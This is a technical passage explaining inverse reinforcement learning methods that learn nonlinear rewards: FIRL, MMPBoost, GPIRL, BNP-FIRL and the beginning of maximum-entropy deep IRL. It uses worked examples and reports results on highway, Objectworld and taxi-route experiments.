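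The demonstrator can also be a program. A planner that chooses every footstep of a walking robot is accurate but slow, so Ratliff and colleagues trained MMPBoost to imitate the body paths it produced on random terrain. They then used the learned costs to guide the footstep planner's search. At the setting commonly used in practice, a search guided by a hand-designed cost map examined on average 11 times as many nodes as one guided by the learned costs for a two-legged robot, and 3.5 times as many for a four-legged one. The ratio for the two-legged robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.

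In all three tests, the designers had chosen base features that were likely to matter. With six versions of one photograph to choose from, for example, MMPBoost had little chance of picking an irrelevant feature. It also never removes a feature, so a poor choice in an early round stays in the model, although the fit can reduce its weight.

### FIRL

Levine and colleagues designed their 2010 algorithm, FIRL, for problems where only a few of many component features matter. For example, a driver's choice of speed might depend on whether police are near but not on the colour of the road. FIRL starts with an empty feature set and alternates between an optimization step and a fitting step.

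The optimization step finds a reward that explains the demonstrations and is as close as possible to the span of the current features. Let Πr be the closest reward to r in that span. The algorithm chooses a reward r(s) and a value V(s) for every state so as to minimise

‖r − Πr‖²

subject to

V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a] for every demonstrated action a in state s

V(s) ≥ r(s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a′] for every other action a′ in every state

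The first constraint makes the value of a demonstrated state equal to the value of taking the expert's action there. The second requires that no other action be better. In demonstrated states, the other actions must also be worse by some margin, because otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all the constraints. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in r and V, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

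Maximum margin planning restricts the reward to the span of the features and allows some disagreement with the expert, whereas FIRL requires agreement with the expert even if the reward then falls outside the span. The current features are too coarse in the parts of the state space where the reward r differs from Πr, its projection onto that span.

The fitting step turns r into new features by fitting a regression tree that predicts r(s) from the component features, choosing at each node the test that most reduces the squared error. Each leaf becomes a feature, equal to 1 for the states in that leaf and 0 for all others. These features replace the old set, so a component feature that no longer helps to predict r disappears from the model. Since every state belongs to exactly one leaf, Πr replaces each state's reward with the average for its leaf.

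### One round on a small example

Suppose a driver chooses between going fast and going slowly, and each choice leads to one state and ends the episode, so the value of a choice is the reward of its state. The component features indicate whether the car is fast, whether police are near and whether the road is red. The demonstrations cover three of the four combinations of police presence and road colour. The driver goes slowly near police on both the grey and the red road, and goes fast on the grey road when no police are near. With a margin of 1, the chosen state must have a reward at least 1 higher than the rejected one.

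| Police near | Road | Speed | Driver's choice | First reward | Leaf average | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | grey | slow | chosen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| yes | grey | fast | rejected | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| yes | red | slow | chosen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| yes | red | fast | rejected | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| no | grey | fast | chosen | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| no | grey | slow | rejected | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
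| no | red | fast | no data | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| no | red | slow | no data | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

With no features yet, the span contains only the zero reward. The first optimization step therefore returns the smallest reward that satisfies the constraints, which is 0.5 for each chosen state, −0.5 for each rejected state and 0 for the two states without data.

The total squared error around the overall average is 1.5. A split on speed lowers it to 1.375, while a split on police or on road colour leaves it at 1.5, so the tree tests speed first. Police is the best next test in both branches, and splitting on it reduces the error to 0.25. Testing road colour as well would remove the remaining error. But the driver's choice already has a higher leaf average than the alternative in all three situations, so the tree can stop there. The new features are its four leaves: fast near police, fast without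 police, slow near police and slow without police.

In the second round, the optimization step searches for a reward that keeps the margin and is constant within each leaf. The last column of the table is such a reward, with an objective of zero. Under this reward, going fast is now also better on a red road without police, a situation the driver never faced. No linear reward in the three component features could explain these choices, because the weight on speed would have to be negative near police and positive elsewhere.

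The algorithm can stop when the objective reaches zero. The reward is then a weighted sum of the current features and satisfies the constraints, so a new tree would not improve it. An implementation also needs a limit on the number of rounds, since a new tree does not always reduce the objective.

The example also shows a weakness of choosing one test at a time. If the driver had also gone fast on the red road without police, all eight rewards would be 0.5 or −0.5, and no first split would reduce the error, because speed and police would matter only in combination. A tree that broke the tie by testing road colour first would need eight leaves instead of four to represent the same reward.

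### The highway experiment

Levine and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated three-lane highway where most of the features were distractors. The learner can change lanes and drive at speeds from 1 to 4, where 1 is the speed of the other traffic. In a later simulator that they modelled on this one, the other vehicles are civilian or police cars and motorcycles. The features include the learner's speed and lane and, for each lane, the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind in front and behind.

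The two experts were a "lawful" driver, who goes fast but slows down in the right-hand lane, and an "outlaw" driver, who slows down only near police. Each rule depends on speed in combination with another feature, so neither reward is linear in the component features.

MMPBoost used trees of depth 5 and ran for 8 rounds. Because it cannot select features, Levine and colleagues also tried two versions that started with a single feature and could add others only through the trees. MMPBoost (S) started with the indicator for speed 1, and MMPBoost (L) with the indicator for the middle lane. Both ran for 16 rounds. Starting with speed 1 helped MMPBoost (S) somewhat, because the other algorithms' most common mistake was to drive at that speed.

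In the results below, misprediction measures how often the learned policy's action differs from the expert's. Distance is the distance between their feature expectations.

| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Distance | Speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
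| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL came closest to both experts. Its misprediction rate for the lawful driver was only about 4 percentage points lower than standard MMPBoost's, but its feature expectations were more than four times closer to the expert's. Misprediction is a crude measure here because, as Arora and Doshi pointed out, it counts a harmless lane change and a serious mistake equally. FIRL's actions differed from the expert's almost a quarter of the time, but it still drove at nearly the right speed.

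Average speed can mislead too. MMPBoost (S) matched the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places. But videos of its policies show that it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane when imitating the lawful driver, and often sped near police when imitating the outlaw. Standard MMPBoost drove a short distance and then slowed to speed 1, as the linear method did.

Boosting added almost nothing on the highway, although it had made a large difference on the aerial photograph. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the distractor features. Standard MMPBoost begins with a linear fit to all the features, but so many were irrelevant that the fit did not find a reasonable reward, and the trees could not correct it.

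They attribute the failure of the other two versions to MMPBoost's classifier being trained on only two paths, the expert's and the planner's. Suppose the paths differ in five states each, and a distractor takes the value 0 or 1 at random in each of these ten. It separates the two paths perfectly with probability 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Among several hundred distractors, one is quite likely to do so by chance, and the two paths give the classifier no basis for choosing the true cause instead. FIRL's optimization step covers the whole state space, so if a distractor gave a high reward to some distant part of the road, the expert's failure to go there could violate a constraint.

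Levine and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and suggest a proper theoretical comparison as future work. The two algorithms also differ in other ways that could matter. For example, FIRL replaces its whole feature set in every round. FIRL's own designers ran the experiments comparing the two, and they tried a variety of settings for MMPBoost but tested only one type of environment.

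### Limits of the component features and the trees

FIRL does not assume that the reward is linear in the component features, but a person still has to supply those features, and a regression tree cannot make up for a missing one.

The component features must also be discrete, so someone has to choose the thresholds for each distance in advance. Whole-number thresholds like Objectworld's cannot exactly represent a reward that changes at 2.5 cells. MMPBoost does not need this step because its trees can learn thresholds on numbers such as image brightness.

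Tree learning does not require a fixed list of features. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a decision tree for ordinary supervised learning in which a language model writes code for new features whenever a leaf needs splitting. FIRL's optimization step supplies a number for each state, which makes its fitting step a supervised problem too, so this kind of tree could in principle be used there.

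A single tree is also limited because each state belongs to exactly one leaf. Suppose a driver has ten independent preferences, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward. A linear reward needs ten weights to express them. A single tree has to repeat the test for the second preference in both branches of the first, then the test for the third in all four branches, and so on, so it may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Each leaf then contains few states, which makes its average less reliable, and a deeper tree has more chances to split on a distractor. MMPBoost handles such rewards more easily because it adds the outputs of several trees, so each tree can deal with one or two preferences.

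Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the rewards that FIRL can learn as a "limited set of nonlinear rewards". A deep enough tree can represent any function of yes-or-no component features, but in practice the available data and a search that adds one test at a time keep the trees small.

FIRL also scales poorly with the number of states. Its quadratic program has two unknowns for every state and one constraint for every state-action pair, so a 32 by 32 grid with five actions gives 2,048 unknowns and 5,120 constraints. By contrast, MMPBoost needs only a planner that can find a good path.

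### Imperfect experts

FIRL's constraints require the expert to be optimal in every demonstrated state. In the small example, suppose the driver once goes fast near police on the red road by mistake. If the demonstrations also include the correct choice in that situation, then each of the two states must have a reward at least 1 higher than the other, and the quadratic program has no solution. If they include only the mistake, a solution exists, but it is worse than none because the reward has to favour speeding near police on red roads, which makes road colour a relevant feature.

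When Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on noisy demonstrations in Objectworld in 2011, it similarly learned an overly complex reward that would have made the expert's mistakes optimal. Their Gaussian process method outperformed it.

Maximum margin planning, and therefore MMPBoost, tolerates some mistakes because it penalises violations of its conditions instead of forbidding them. But it does not model how often an expert errs or which errors are likely. Levine and Koltun (2012) write in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that most earlier methods assumed demonstrations that were optimal, or nearly so, for the whole task. They give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. A learner that treats the route as optimal has to find some feature of the roads that explains it, and it can usually find one when there are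 many distractors.

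## Gaussian processes and Bayesian priors over logical features

Unlike FIRL, two later methods can learn nonlinear rewards from imperfect demonstrations because they use a probabilistic model of the expert. They also use a prior that gives simple reward functions a higher probability than complicated ones, so they choose a more complicated reward only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely.

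In 2011, Levine and colleagues designed GPIRL (Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning), which uses a prior that favours rewards that change smoothly with a few of the features. Choi and Kim designed BNP-FIRL in 2013. Its prior favours rewards that a few logical formulas can express. "BNP" stands for Bayesian nonparametric, which here means that the method doesn't fix the number of formulas in advance.

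### A Gaussian process over rewards

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in this case reward functions. It gives the rewards of any group of states a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel gives the covariance of each pair of rewards, or how closely they vary together.

Suppose every reward has a mean of zero and the same variance, and the learner observes that one state has a reward of 5. Its best prediction of a second state's reward is 5 times the correlation between the two rewards. That is 4.5 if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.5 if it is 0.1.

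The kernel in GPIRL computes the covariance from the feature values x and x′ of the two states:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

Here β is the overall variance of the rewards, and λₖ is the relevance weight of feature k. According to *Sparsity by Default* (2026), researchers selecting variables with a Gaussian process first try learning a separate weight for each input.

Suppose two Objectworld cells differ by 2 in their distance to colour 1 and by 5 in their distance to colour 3, a distractor. If both features have a weight of 0.5, the correlation between the cells' rewards is exp(−7.25), or about 0.0007, so knowing one reward barely helps the learner predict the other. If the weight on colour 3 is zero, the correlation rises to exp(−1), or about 0.37. Removing a distractor therefore lets the learner apply what it learns in one cell to many others.

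### The objective and the relevance weights

Ordinary Gaussian process regression starts with observed outputs, but an inverse reinforcement learner never observes a reward. GPIRL therefore treats the rewards u at a chosen set of n points in feature space as unknowns. It searches for the values of u and of the kernel parameters θ (β and all the λₖ) that maximise

log P(D | r) + log P(u | θ) + log P(θ)

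The first term is the maximum entropy likelihood of the demonstrations D. To compute it, GPIRL needs a reward for every state, and it uses the process's best guess given u:

r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

K_uu holds the covariances among the n chosen points, and K_ru holds those between all states and the chosen points. The second term is the likelihood of u under the process:

log P(u | θ) = −½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| − (n/2) log 2π

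The first part of this expression penalises rewards that do not fit the kernel, such as very different rewards at two highly correlated points. The second part penalises kernels that allow many different patterns of reward.

An example with two points shows how these penalties set the relevance weights. Suppose two cells differ only in their distance to colour 3, and β is 10. A low weight on colour 3 gives the two rewards a correlation of 0.9, and a high weight gives them a correlation of 0.1. Leaving out the constant, the log-likelihood of u is:

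| Rewards of the two cells | Low weight (correlation 0.9) | High weight (correlation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | −0.47 − 1.47 = −1.95 | −0.82 − 2.30 = −3.12 |
| 3 and −3 | −9.00 − 1.47 = −10.47 | −1.00 − 2.30 = −3.30 |

The low weight is about 3 times as likely as the high one if the cells have equal rewards, but the high weight is about 1,300 times as likely if they have opposite rewards. The weight on colour 3 therefore falls towards zero unless the demonstrations are hard to explain without giving such cells different rewards. A single mistake by the expert is rarely enough evidence to prevent this, because the maximum entropy model can account for it as noise.

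### Preventing degenerate solutions

The same formula has a flaw when the learner can choose the rewards. As the correlation in the example approaches 1, the determinant |K_uu| approaches zero and −½ log|K_uu| grows without limit. In ordinary regression, the observed data prevent this. In GPIRL, the learner could set all the rewards near zero and drive |K_uu| toward zero, which would give an unlimited score to a reward that does not explain the demonstrations.

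Levine and colleagues prevent this in two ways. First, they assume a little noise in the positions of the chosen points, which adds 0.01 to the squared difference in each feature between any two of them. Two points can then never be perfectly correlated as long as some feature has a positive weight. Second, they include a penalty in the prior on θ:

log P(θ) = −½ tr(K_uu⁻²) − Σₖ log(λₖ + 1)

The trace term becomes very large when two points are almost redundant. In the example, its penalty rises from 0.5 at a correlation of 0.9 to 50 at 0.99, while the determinant term improves by only 1.1. The last term encourages the learner to concentrate relevance in a few features. For example, ten weights of 1 add a penalty of 6.9, whereas one weight of 10 adds 2.4.

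The objective can have several local maxima, so the optimiser may stop at a poor one. Levine and colleagues restart it from a few random settings to reduce this risk.

### Inducing points

GPIRL directly learns the rewards of n points, called inducing points. Using the feature values of every state would be simplest, but each optimisation step inverts K_uu, which takes computation that grows with n³. In a 32 by 32 grid, using 256 points instead of all 1,024 reduces the computation for the inversion by a factor of 64. Apart from planning, the rest of the computation grows only linearly with the number of states.

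The number of inducing points needed depends on the complexity of the reward. Two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions, but the locations of those regions are unknown in advance. Levine and colleagues use the feature values of all the states in the demonstrations as inducing points, then add those of random states until they reach the desired number.

The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that this choice affects whether the solution can cover the true reward and how much computation is needed. The predicted reward returns to zero far from every inducing point, whatever the true reward is. This could matter on transfer if a new environment contains feature combinations that no inducing point resembles.

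### GPIRL on Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL with FIRL and with linear maximum entropy learning, with and without a prior that favours few nonzero weights. On 32 by 32 Objectworld grids with two colours, they varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 128 and repeated each test on 8 random grids. Sixteen demonstrations of 8 steps visit at most an eighth of the cells, but with that many or more, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true reward, including in the transfer environments.

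They then fixed the number of demonstrations at 32 and increased the number of colours from 2 to 12. GPIRL continued to perform well as the number of distractors increased. The other methods improved with more demonstrations but remained worse than GPIRL.

The linear comparison is informative because both methods use the same model of the expert and differ only in the reward. The comparison with FIRL is harder to interpret because the simulated expert followed the maximum entropy policy, so it made the kinds of mistakes that GPIRL's model allows for and FIRL's rules out. But noise is not the only reason FIRL did worse. When Choi and Kim later used optimal demonstrations in Objectworld, BNP-FIRL outperformed FIRL, and GPIRL did about as well as BNP-FIRL.

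On the simulated highway, the target policy was to drive as fast as possible, except within two car-lengths of a police vehicle, where the limit was twice the speed of traffic. With discrete features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the training road but much better on new roads. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the training road but depended on the wrong features.

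Levine and colleagues also recorded a person trying to follow the police rule in the driving simulator. With 2 to 16 of these demonstrations, GPIRL again recovered the rule more accurately than the other methods, and did about as well as with simulated demonstrations. This suggests that the maximum entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well, at least for this task. However, the researchers had written the rule themselves, so the component features were certain to include the relevant ones.

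Levine and Koltun later used the same kind of reward for continuous control problems. Their linear method needed fewer demonstrations when suitable features were available, but their Gaussian process method could work with much less expressive features.

### Using the uncertainty

A Gaussian process also provides a variance for each reward, but GPIRL uses only the mean when it plans. Levine and colleagues suggested that a cautious agent could avoid states where the variance is high. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested a related idea in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method learns a joint normal distribution over the long-term values of actions and derives the uncertainty about the reward from that distribution.

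In 100 random 8 by 8 grids, a policy that maximised the average reward scored 70.8 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal. A more cautious policy, which maximised the average over the worst 10% of plausible rewards, scored somewhat lower, at 66.9. When Bajgar and colleagues assessed the worst 10% with a slower, more accurate method, the cautious policy scored 49.7, barely more than the ordinary policy's 49.0.

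### Composite features as formulas

BNP-FIRL returns to the linear reward r = Φw, but it learns the features Φ as well as the weights w. A person supplies M component features, each of which is true or false in every state. Each composite feature is a conjunction of some of them, any of which may be negated. Three sets of yes-or-no variables define these formulas:

- xₘ records whether component feature m is in use at all.
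- Zₘₖ records whether it belongs to composite feature k.
- Uₘₖ records whether it appears there as it is or negated.

The distance to the nearest object of colour i is dᵢ. For the composite feature "d₁ < 3 and not d₂ < 2", Z is 1 for the two component features, and U marks the second as negated. If x for "d₂ < 2" changes to 0, that condition disappears from every composite feature.

The expert model resembles the maximum entropy model. The expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(ηQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and η describes how reliable the expert is.

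### The Indian buffet process

The number of composite features needed is not known in advance, so Choi and Kim use a prior on Z that allows any number of columns, the Indian buffet process. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012) credits this process to Griffiths and Ghahramani. The name comes from a description in which customers choose dishes one after another from an endless buffet. In BNP-FIRL, the customers are component features and the dishes are composite features.

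The number of composite features that the first component feature joins has a Poisson distribution with mean α. The i-th component feature joins each existing composite feature with probability ζ/i, where ζ is the number of component features already in that composite feature. It also joins new composite features, whose number has a Poisson distribution with mean α/i. The order of the component features does not affect the probability of the result.

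Under the prior, the expected number of composite features is α(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/M), where M is the number of component features. With four colours on a 32 by 32 grid, M is 128, so the expected number is about 5.4 if α is 1. It grows very slowly as M increases.

The buffet process alone would not keep the formulas short. Each component feature joins α composite features on average, so with α = 1, 128 component features would add about 128 conditions across 5.4 formulas, or roughly 24 per formula. The variables xₘ shorten the formulas because their separate prior allows most component features to be switched off, and a feature that is off has no effect on any formula.

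### Sampling formulas and weights

No formula gives the most probable combination of features and weights directly. BNP-FIRL instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that makes a long series of random changes and visits each possible reward in proportion to its probability. Each pass of the algorithm has five steps:

1. For each component feature, choose at random whether it is in use, with probabilities that depend on the prior and on how well the resulting reward explains the demonstrations.
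2. Choose in the same way whether each component feature is negated in each formula.
3. Choose whether each component feature belongs to each formula that others already use.
4. Propose new formulas with random weights, and accept them with a probability that depends on how much they improve the likelihood.
5. Propose a small random change to each weight, and accept or reject it by a similar rule that also takes account of the prior on the weights.

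If two of the 128 component features already belong to a formula, the prior odds that a particular third feature also belongs are 2 to 126. Including it is therefore more probable than leaving it out only if it makes the demonstrations more than 63 times as likely.

With four formulas, a pass includes more than a thousand such choices. Many don't affect the reward because they concern component features that are switched off, but whenever the reward changes, the algorithm has to solve the decision process again to compute Q*. GPIRL can instead follow a gradient and update all its parameters together.

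Choi and Kim average the reward over the samples for planning. They cannot average the formulas because the number of formulas varies between samples, so they display the formulas from the most probable sample.

### The formulas learned on Objectworld

On a 32 by 32 Objectworld grid, BNP-FIRL found four composite features:

| Weight | Formula |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | d₁ < 3 and d₂ < 2 |
| −11.53 | d₁ < 3 and not d₂ < 2 |
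| −7.29 | d₁ < 3 and not d₂ < 2 and d₃ < 9 |
| 0.51 | not d₃ < 9 |

The first two formulas are exactly the two conditions under which the true reward is not zero. The other two involve colour 3, a distractor. To see how much this matters, we can add up the weights of all the formulas that hold in each kind of cell and divide by 8.61, since rescaling does not change the optimal policy:

| Cell | True reward | Learned, d₃ < 9 | Learned, d₃ ≥ 9 |
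|---|---|---|---|
| near both colours | 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| near colour 1 only | −2 | −2.19 | −1.28 |
| anywhere else | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The learned reward ranks the three kinds of cell correctly at every distance from colour 3. Its errors are small compared with the differences between the kinds, but they would give an agent with no rewarding cell in reach a slight reason to move away from colour 3.

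FIRL produced 21 features for the same problem. BNP-FIRL also had a lower expected value difference than FIRL, both on the training grids and on ten new grids per training grid. Choi and Kim attribute the better performance mainly to BNP-FIRL's ability to add up several composite features in the same state, while FIRL allows only one.

Objectworld suits BNP-FIRL particularly well because the true reward is a sum of two short conjunctions of the supplied features. On the highway, where the police rule also has this form, BNP-FIRL again beat FIRL but did slightly worse than GPIRL.

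### Noisy demonstrations and an independent test

Choi and Kim also tested demonstrations from an Objectworld expert that chose a random action with probability 0.2. BNP-FIRL outperformed both GPIRL and FIRL on these demonstrations. Choi and Kim suspect that BNP-FIRL's likelihood is especially robust to noise, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the likelihood from that of the prior. Both GPIRL and BNP-FIRL assume that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas this expert's random actions did not depend on the reward lost.

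*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Budhraja and Oates, 2016) compared GPIRL and BNP-FIRL on 16 by 16 grids where every cell had a random reward and the features encoded its row and column. When some of the agent's moves were random, BNP-FIRL predicted the expert's actions at least as well as GPIRL. When no moves were random, each was more accurate under one of the two types of decision process tested. GPIRL was the fastest method in every setting.

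### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

To test BNP-FIRL on real behaviour, Choi and Kim used GPS records of 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, covering 1,137 miles on a road network of 20,531 segments. The component features described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared the same formulas and weights. The weights had to be negative, so each formula could only lower the reward.

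They tested each method on trips it had not learned from. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of the distance on the correct roads.

| Method | Turn accuracy | Route accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set from how often drivers used each feature | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum entropy, component features | 80.27% | 42.80% |
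| Bayesian, component features | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| BNP-FIRL, average over samples | 86.28% | 48.70% |

The fourth row is the best comparison for judging the composite features, because that method is also Bayesian but uses only the component features. BNP-FIRL improved on its route accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two figures. The larger gap between BNP-FIRL and maximum entropy learning is therefore due more to other differences between the methods. Choi and Kim left out FIRL and GPIRL because neither was easy to adapt to many destinations with a shared reward.

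BNP-FIRL learned nine formulas. The highest cost, 2.40, was for a hard left turn. The next highest, 1.98, was for any highway turn except a soft right, which is how drivers usually take an exit. The formulas overlap, so comparing roads requires adding the costs of all the formulas that apply to each. Driving straight along a one-way, three-lane highway segment with a limit above 40 mph has a total cost of 1.38 + 0.27 = 1.65, compared with 0.41 + 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.64 for a two-way, two-lane primary street with a limit of 20 to 30 mph.

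Choi and Kim attribute the preference for ordinary streets to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. But none of the component features they list measures the length of a segment, and conjunctions of those features can't measure it either, so a long segment gets the same reward as a short one of the same kind.

### What each prior makes hard to learn

GPIRL's basic kernel has difficulty with sharp thresholds. Suppose the reward changes between distances of 2.5 and 3.5 from an object, so the rewards at those distances should have a correlation of only 0.1. This requires a relevance weight of 4.6. But the same weight applies at every distance, so the correlation between distances of 10 and 12 falls to 0.0001, even if the reward is the same at both. The learner then needs many more inducing points to cover the flat part of the reward.

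Levine and colleagues used a second kernel for such rewards when the features were continuous. It first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve with a learned centre and width. If the centre is 3 and the curve is steep, distances of 2 and 4 become very different, while distances of 10 and 12 become almost identical. GPIRL can therefore learn thresholds that a person has to supply to FIRL and BNP-FIRL, but the extra parameters create more local maxima.

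BNP-FIRL easily represents thresholds that are among its component features, but it has difficulty with gradual changes. A reward that falls steadily over 30 cells needs about 30 formulas of the form "d < j", each with its own weight. GPIRL can represent the same slope with a low relevance weight and a few inducing points.

Rewards with many separate parts are also harder for BNP-FIRL. In 4 by 4 grids, Budhraja and Oates found that its share of wrong actions rose from 23% with one goal to 50% with four. But each run had only four single-step demonstrations, so the lack of data probably explains part of the increase.

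Some rules are hard for both methods. In the Binaryworld benchmark, a cell's reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue and −1 if exactly five are. Changing one cell's colour can reverse the reward, so the reward is far from smooth. Listing every pattern with four blue cells would take 126 formulas.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) notes that GPIRL depends on states with similar features having similar rewards. It adds another Gaussian process that first transforms the features, so that states with similar rewards can be close together. In the paper's tests, this deeper model outperformed GPIRL even on Objectworld, both in training and on transfer.

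Both methods replace the assumption that the reward is linear in the supplied features with other assumptions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) states that, for kernels, assuming the reward belongs to the kernel's space of functions is the counterpart of assuming it is linear in given features. That space can be much larger than the set of linear functions, but two states with identical features still receive the same reward.

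Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, argue that BNP-FIRL selects features rather than learning them, because a person supplies its inputs. This understates the method, which finds conjunctions that were not among those inputs. However, all the information in those conjunctions comes from their component features, so the objection is correct in that respect.

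### Reading the learned features

BNP-FIRL's formulas are readable because they combine a few conditions that already have names. GPIRL instead returns a relevance weight for each feature and a reward for each inducing point. The weights may indicate that speed and distance to the police matter, but not that speeding is bad only near the police. That relationship depends on the rewards at many inducing points, so a person has to plot the reward to see it.

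Even the relevance weights can be a misleading guide to which features matter. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) shows that, in ordinary regression, inputs with nonlinear effects get higher weights than those with linear effects, even when both matter equally for prediction. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) adds that the data do not determine the weights well on their own, because a change in the overall variance can partly offset a change in the weights.

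The formulas need careful interpretation too, because different sets can express the same reward. In Objectworld, for example, a weight of −2 on "near colour 1" and 3 on "near both" is equivalent to −2 on "near colour 1 only" and 1 on "near both". The displayed formulas also come from one sample, while the agent normally acts on the average of many. Using one sample instead of the average made almost no difference on the taxi data, but Budhraja and Oates report that the average predicts actions significantly better than the most probable sample.

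Newer Gaussian process methods give up some of this readability to handle richer inputs. In Bajgar and colleagues' method, a neural network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, and the kernel compares those numbers instead of features that a person has named. It can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, and it scored 19.7 at Pong, compared with 20.0 for a leading imitation method that does not track uncertainty.

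## Neural-network rewards trained with the maximum entropy method

GPIRL and BNP-FIRL fix in advance how features may combine, GPIRL through a kernel and BNP-FIRL through logical conjunctions. A neural network can instead learn the combinations. It consists of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that uses it is called a rectified linear unit. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the units in the middle, or hidden, layers act as composite features, and the last layer turns them into a reward.

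In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues showed how to train a neural-network reward with the maximum entropy likelihood. They call the method Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or DeepIRL.

### How demonstrations train the network

Neural networks usually learn from examples of correct outputs, but demonstrations do not contain the correct reward of any state. The maximum entropy method instead trains the network with the gradient of the demonstrations' likelihood, which gives the direction in which each state's reward should change.

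Let μ_ζ(s) be the number of times that path ζ visits state s. The total reward of the path is the sum of μ_ζ(s)r(s) over all states, so the log-likelihood of one demonstration is

log P(ζ | r) = Σₛ μ_ζ(s) r(s) − log Z(r)

Now differentiate with respect to the reward of a single state s. The first term gives μ_ζ(s). The second gives

∂ log Z / ∂r(s) = Σ_ζ′ P(ζ′ | r) μ_ζ′(s) = E[μ(s)]

which is the number of visits to s that the model expects under the current reward. If μ_D(s) is the average number of visits in the demonstrations, then

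∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]

The network's weights θ affect the likelihood only through the rewards, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

The first factor is positive in states that the expert visits more often than the model predicts. The second factor is how much each weight affects the state's reward. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, computes this by applying the chain rule one layer at a time from the output back to the input. A penalty on large weights adds one more term to the gradient.

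The linear method is the special case of a network with one layer and no bias. Then r(s) = θ·φ(s), so ∂r(s)/∂θ is simply φ(s), and the gradient becomes

Σₛ μ_D(s) φ(s) − Σₛ E[μ(s)] φ(s)

These are the expert's feature counts minus the model's, as in Ziebart and colleagues' method. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists convex optimisation among the strengths of the maximum entropy approach. With a linear reward, this means gradient ascent cannot stop at a poor local maximum, but that advantage is lost when the reward network has hidden layers.

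### One iteration

Each iteration of DeepIRL has five steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The network computes a reward for every state from that state's features.
2. **Soft value iteration.** The algorithm applies the softened planning equations repeatedly until the values stop changing, which gives the model's policy.
3. **Visit propagation.** All the probability begins at the starting state. The algorithm moves it forward one step at a time according to the policy and the transition probabilities, and adds up how much passes through each state. The totals are the expected visits E[μ(s)].
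4. **Comparison.** It subtracts the expected visits from the expert's visits, which gives one error per state.
5. **Backpropagation.** It passes these errors back through the network and adjusts the weights.

In a small example, an agent takes one step to one of three cells. As before, x₁ and x₂ indicate whether a cell is near colour 1 and near colour 2. The network has one hidden unit, h = relu(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), and the reward is r = wh. All three weights start at 1. In ten demonstrations, the expert goes eight times to the cell near both colours and twice to the cell near only colour 2.

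| Cell | h | Reward | Expected visits | Expert's visits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near both | 2 | 2 | 0.576 | 0.8 | 0.224 |
| near colour 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0.212 | 0 | −0.212 |
| near colour 2 only | 1 | 1 | 0.212 | 0.2 | −0.012 |

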